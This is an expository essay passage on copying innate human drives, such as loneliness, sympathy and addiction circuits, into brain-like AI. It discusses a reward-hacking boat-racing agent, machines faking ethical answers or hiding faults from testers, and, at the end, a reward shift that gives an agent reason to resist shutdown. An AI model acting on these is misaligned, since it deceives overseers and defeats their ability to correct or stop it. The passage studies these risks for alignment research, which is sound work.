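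The third result suggests that the neurons produce an unpleasant state, as Byrnes would expect of a drive. The mice also needed to touch another mouse to satisfy the drive. The cells matched types that the laboratory had already catalogued in an atlas of the region. The isolation neurons belonged to one excitatory type, and about 80 percent of the reunion neurons belonged to one inhibitory type. This match is encouraging for anyone who wants to identify drives one at a time.

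An engineer could copy the basic mechanism of loneliness in a robot with a variant of Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The robot's need for company could rise by 1 for each day alone, up to a maximum of 5, and return to 0 after an hour of contact. After five days alone, that hour would earn a reward of 5. The formula would make the robot look for company, but it wouldn't make the robot care whether its companion was enjoying the visit. That would require something more like sympathy, and the circuits for sympathy are still unknown.

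Later research suggests even loneliness is more complicated than this. The brainstem also contains dopamine neurons that respond to isolation. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (2025) found that their connections to three different areas have different effects in male mice. One promotes social contact, another avoidance and the third exploration. Copying only the first connection would produce a simpler and perhaps more agreeable drive than the one mice have.

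Isolation can also have the opposite effect on behaviour. *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice* (Grammer, Dryer and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice isolated for a long period when young became less interested in company and more afraid of it. The formula above predicts that they would be as eager for company as possible. Something else changes during a long isolation early in life, and an engineer who copied the circuit from adult mice wouldn't know about it.

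### Whether to work on the drives first

In the 2020 exchange with Hawkins's colleagues, Byrnes suggested that the order of research could affect how safe the result is. He wanted researchers to learn much more about how subcortical structures steer the cortex before anyone finished a fast, fully working artificial cortex. He compared this to Enrico Fermi working out how to control a nuclear reactor before building the first one. If the artificial cortex comes first, its owners will want to use it at once and will probably give it whatever reward function is easiest to write.

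Byrnes said he held the idea with low confidence. One participant objected that nobody can plan for a problem that doesn't exist yet. Restrictions on human cloning, for example, came after scientists had cloned other mammals and knew what cloning involved. Byrnes answered that Numenta's research already gave a fairly concrete idea of the machine it might lead to. He said planning would not prevent every mistake, but it only had to produce better decisions than not planning.

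The cloning example only weakly supports the objection, because a cloned sheep can't interfere with the people who write the rules. A machine might resist correction, so it could be a mistake to wait for the first serious failure before learning how to regulate it.

A more practical objection is that the research might take too long or prove irrelevant. Marblestone supports the programme in his essay for Asterisk, but he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not tell us how to steer a superintelligence. Part of the race Byrnes wanted to influence is also already over, because systems that prove theorems have arrived without the kind of artificial cortex he had in mind.

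Research on steering could also speed up the development it was supposed to precede. According to Byrnes, some steering signals help to organise the learning subsystem, and a machine may need others to become intelligent. Publishing how these signals work would therefore help people build the artificial cortex. This risk is smaller for research on sympathy or loneliness, since Byrnes doubts that intelligence depends on social instincts. That makes the social circuits the best place to start, and mapping them would be useful to psychiatry even if no one built a brain-like machine.

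### Drives that miss their purpose

Even a perfect copy of human drives would include their faults. Chen and Macosko point out that people have innate drives to eat energy-rich food, save effort and seek social approval. These drives served our ancestors well, but the brain circuits that produce them evolve much more slowly than our surroundings have changed. Companies now sell products, such as refined sugar and social media, that satisfy these drives more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did.

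Chen and Macosko compare this to reward hacking. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it found that it could score more by circling to collect bonuses than by finishing the race. The two cases have the same structure, but people often notice what is happening and object to it. The program had only the score to maximize, while someone who wants to stop eating sweets has other drives and goals that conflict with eating them.

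Many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, which is worse than imitating a useful reward. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a simple model of this effect. Normally the reward prediction error shrinks as the brain learns to expect a reward. Redish supposed that a drug adds an amount D that expectation can't cancel, so the error after a dose is never smaller than D.

Suppose D is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. If the reward is ordinary food worth 1, the value of the situation that leads to it rises by 0.2, then by 0.16, and by less each time as it approaches 1. With the drug, every dose raises the value by at least 0.2, so it is at least 10 after 50 doses and eventually exceeds the value of everything else in the person's life.

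The model explains why an addict may value a drug more and more while enjoying it less, but it is too simple. It predicts that a rat will keep learning about new cues for cocaine even when an old cue already signals the drug. When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, the old cue largely prevented the rats from learning about the new one, as it would with food. The brain can apparently learn to expect at least part of a drug's effect.

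Drives can also interfere with one another. In *Social isolation recruits amygdala–medial prefrontal cortex projections to escalate alcohol drinking*, Patel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that male mice drink more alcohol when isolated. A machine with several human drives might likewise respond to one unmet need by pursuing something unrelated, and its designers would struggle to predict what.

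Some of these faults are treatable. Chen and Macosko cite the recent success of GLP-1 drugs, originally developed for diabetes, in treating addiction. The drugs act on hundreds of groups of cells in the steering subsystem and on the learning subsystem, where they affect craving. Engineers would have a great advantage over doctors because they could read and change every setting in an artificial steering subsystem. But they would still have to notice the fault, which a capable machine might have an incentive to hide.

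Contraception is a different kind of failure. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but no innate circuit counts a person's descendants. People have drives for sex and for looking after children, and contraception lets them have sex without having children to look after. They have fewer descendants as a result, but they have usually got what they wanted. Whether this counts as a misfire depends on whether it is judged by evolution's "purpose" or by theirs. The designers of a machine would say that it should be judged by the designers' purposes.

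### The same circuits at different strengths

Psychopathy shows how much intelligent people's values can differ when their social drives differ. Byrnes suspects that everyone has much the same circuits, but that their strengths vary, and that in some people a drive is so weak that it is effectively absent. He doesn't think that psychopaths have a completely different set of circuits, which evolution would be unlikely to produce.

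The two mouse strains that Liu and colleagues studied most closely give a modest example of this. One strain reacted to isolation much more strongly than the other. After three days alone, the two strains had about the same number of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in the strain that reacted more. Two animals can therefore both have the wiring for a social drive but be influenced by it to very different degrees. This doesn't show that psychopathy works the same way, but it makes Byrnes's suggestion more plausible.

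Instruction seems to be a poor substitute for the missing drive. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which someone who had taught psychopaths empathy concluded that the course had been a "finishing school" where they learned to fake empathy, which they then used to manipulate people. Byrnes says that appeals to self-interest, such as the wish to stay out of prison, have been more successful at making the most destructive psychopaths less destructive. A machine trained to talk about ethics might similarly learn what its trainers wanted to hear.

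A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2 percent of the general adult population meet the standard clinical checklist's threshold for psychopathy, although less strict measures gave higher figures. This suggests that the usual human settings produce some concern for others in the great majority of people. But a company could make a million copies of one machine, and any error in its settings would be in every copy. Careful testing of the original would help, unless the machine had learned to fake the right answers.

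### Evolution or childhood

Researchers who agree on these facts disagree about what they imply for training an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treat human evolution as a warning. For millions of years, natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes. Yet it produced humans, who want sweetness, sex and friendship instead, and who invented sucralose and contraceptives once they were clever enough. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted these desires and inventions.

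Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training has the same weakness. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well, without choosing or understanding the motives behind that behaviour. Different motives could produce the same good behaviour in training, but they would lead to different behaviour once the system was powerful enough to have new options. Similarly, people's taste for sweetness led to sucralose only after they had learned chemistry.

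The system also might not regret the difference. Byrnes retells a joke in which aliens announce that they designed the human brain and made a mistake. People were supposed to want to eat their children, but they love them instead. The aliens ask everyone to step into a machine that will correct the error. No parent would agree, even knowing what the designers had intended.

*The shard theory of human values* (2022), by Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, argues that the human example gives grounds for hope. Turner also helped prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Pope and Turner's assumptions are close to Byrnes's: the cortex learns from scratch, and fairly simple innate circuits supply the reward. Their theory is about how values then form during one person's life.

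Suppose a baby sips some juice. An innate circuit detects the sugar and triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just beforehand, such as reaching for a pouch it could see. After many such episodes, the sight or thought of juice activates a group of learned tendencies that favour getting some, which Pope and Turner call a *shard*. As the child's world model improves, the shard begins to influence plans, and the child may walk to the kitchen because the juice is there. Other shards form around parents, friends and games, and an adult's values result from many shards competing and compromising.

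On this account, people come to want things in the world, not the reward signal. Turner argues that this is why most people don't want to try heroin, even though they know it would be intensely rewarding. Given what they value now, they don't want a future in which they would care about little besides heroin. This is a good argument against the idea that every learner must end up seeking reward, although the experiments on o3 show that some do.

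Pope and Turner conclude that people are the best available evidence about how to produce a mind with good values. Billions of people care about their families and friends, although no gene encodes the concept of a friend. If simple circuits reliably lead to such values, researchers can study how and try to reproduce the process in a machine, without necessarily copying the circuits.

The two sides disagree about what AI training should be compared with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with natural selection, and shard theorists compare it with learning during a lifetime. In 2023 Pope argued that natural selection is a misleading comparison because it could change only the genes, which set up a learning process and its rewards, and never corrected a person's values as they formed. Developers, by contrast, can watch a system throughout its training and reward or penalise what it does at any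 point.

Contraception shows a trained mind abandoning the target of its training if training is like evolution, but not if it is like learning within a lifetime, because nobody's brain ever rewarded them for the number of their descendants. Pope similarly argues that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their innate circuits rewarded them for it. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

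The lifetime comparison is the better one for the machine that Byrnes imagines, because engineers would write its reward function and it would then learn from scratch, as a child does. But the engineers would also have to choose the rewards, as evolution did for humans. They would want the machine to care about human welfare, and would have to write a simpler rule that they hoped would lead to that. Evolution's failure to get what it selected for is relevant to this choice, even if it has little bearing on the learning that follows.

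Byrnes agrees with shard theorists that values form within a lifetime and that researchers should study how. But he expects a machine to turn out ruthless unless it has something like the circuits behind human sympathy and pride. The cases above support him on this point. Psychopaths grow up in ordinary families and learn the same language and customs as everyone else, yet they acquire very different values. The reliability that Pope and Turner point to is among people with nearly the same innate drives.

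Both sides can draw on later work by Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 studied a small network that others had trained to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The network seemed to have acquired two goals, each active in different situations, as shard theory would predict. The researchers could often steer the mouse towards a place they chose by changing a single number inside the network.

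Shard theorists hoped for this ability to find and adjust a goal. But the designers had rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese, and it also learned to seek the corner. This is a simple example of the failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which training does not instil its target. More varied mazes would probably have prevented this particular mistake, but it is harder to know which variations matter when the goal is human welfare.

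### Whether the machine would suffer

Copying human drives also raises a moral objection, because it might create something that suffers. Many of the drives work by making a situation unpleasant. Liu and colleagues' mice avoided the chamber where light switched on their isolation neurons, and in Byrnes's theory a sympathetic person helps a miserable friend partly because the friend's misery is painful to think about. A machine with working copies of these circuits might feel lonely or distressed, and its owners could run thousands of copies of it.

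The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a general version of this argument in 2021. He called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out suffering, and that software could multiply any suffering enormously. The objection is strongest against copying brain circuits faithfully, because a close copy is more likely to share whatever lets the original feel.

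Hawkins's approach avoids much of the problem. He argues in *A Thousand Brains* that a machine could be conscious and still have no fear of being switched off, because fear comes from the old brain. If he is right, leaving out the old brain is easier and also kinder to the machine. But the circuits that may cause suffering include those that produce concern, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to care about people.

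The main reply is that engineers can copy what a drive does without copying how it feels. A reward in a computer program is a number that changes what the program does next, and few people believe that a chess program suffers when it receives −1 for losing. An artificial drive could use the same kind of number to make a machine avoid harming people. This reply is convincing for simple programs but becomes less certain as the machine gets more like a brain, because nobody knows what else a system needs before a negative signal becomes painful.

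Some people would therefore remove the negative rewards. Only the differences between rewards affect what an agent prefers, as long as it never stops running. In the earlier Sympathy Reward example, a friend's misery gave a reward of −4, and the friend's happiness could give +4. Adding 4 to every reward turns these into 0 and 8, and the agent has just as much reason to help.

Adding 4 to every reward might not spare the machine any suffering. If the discount γ is 0.9, the change raises the value of every state by 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40. The extra terms in the reward prediction error are then 4 + 0.9 × 40 − 40 = 0, so the errors don't change. The change therefore prevents suffering if suffering depends on the reward being negative, but makes no difference if it depends on things turning out worse than expected.

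The change could also make the machine less safe. Suppose that being switched off means a reward of 0 from then on. Before the change, a machine whose rewards averaged 0 had no general reason to prefer staying on. Afterwards, staying on is worth 40 and being off is worth 0, so the change gives the machine a reason to resist being switched off, even though it was meant kindly. The engineers could cancel this by giving the machine a reward of 40 whenever someone switched it off, but if they set that reward too high, the machine would have a reason to get itself switched off.
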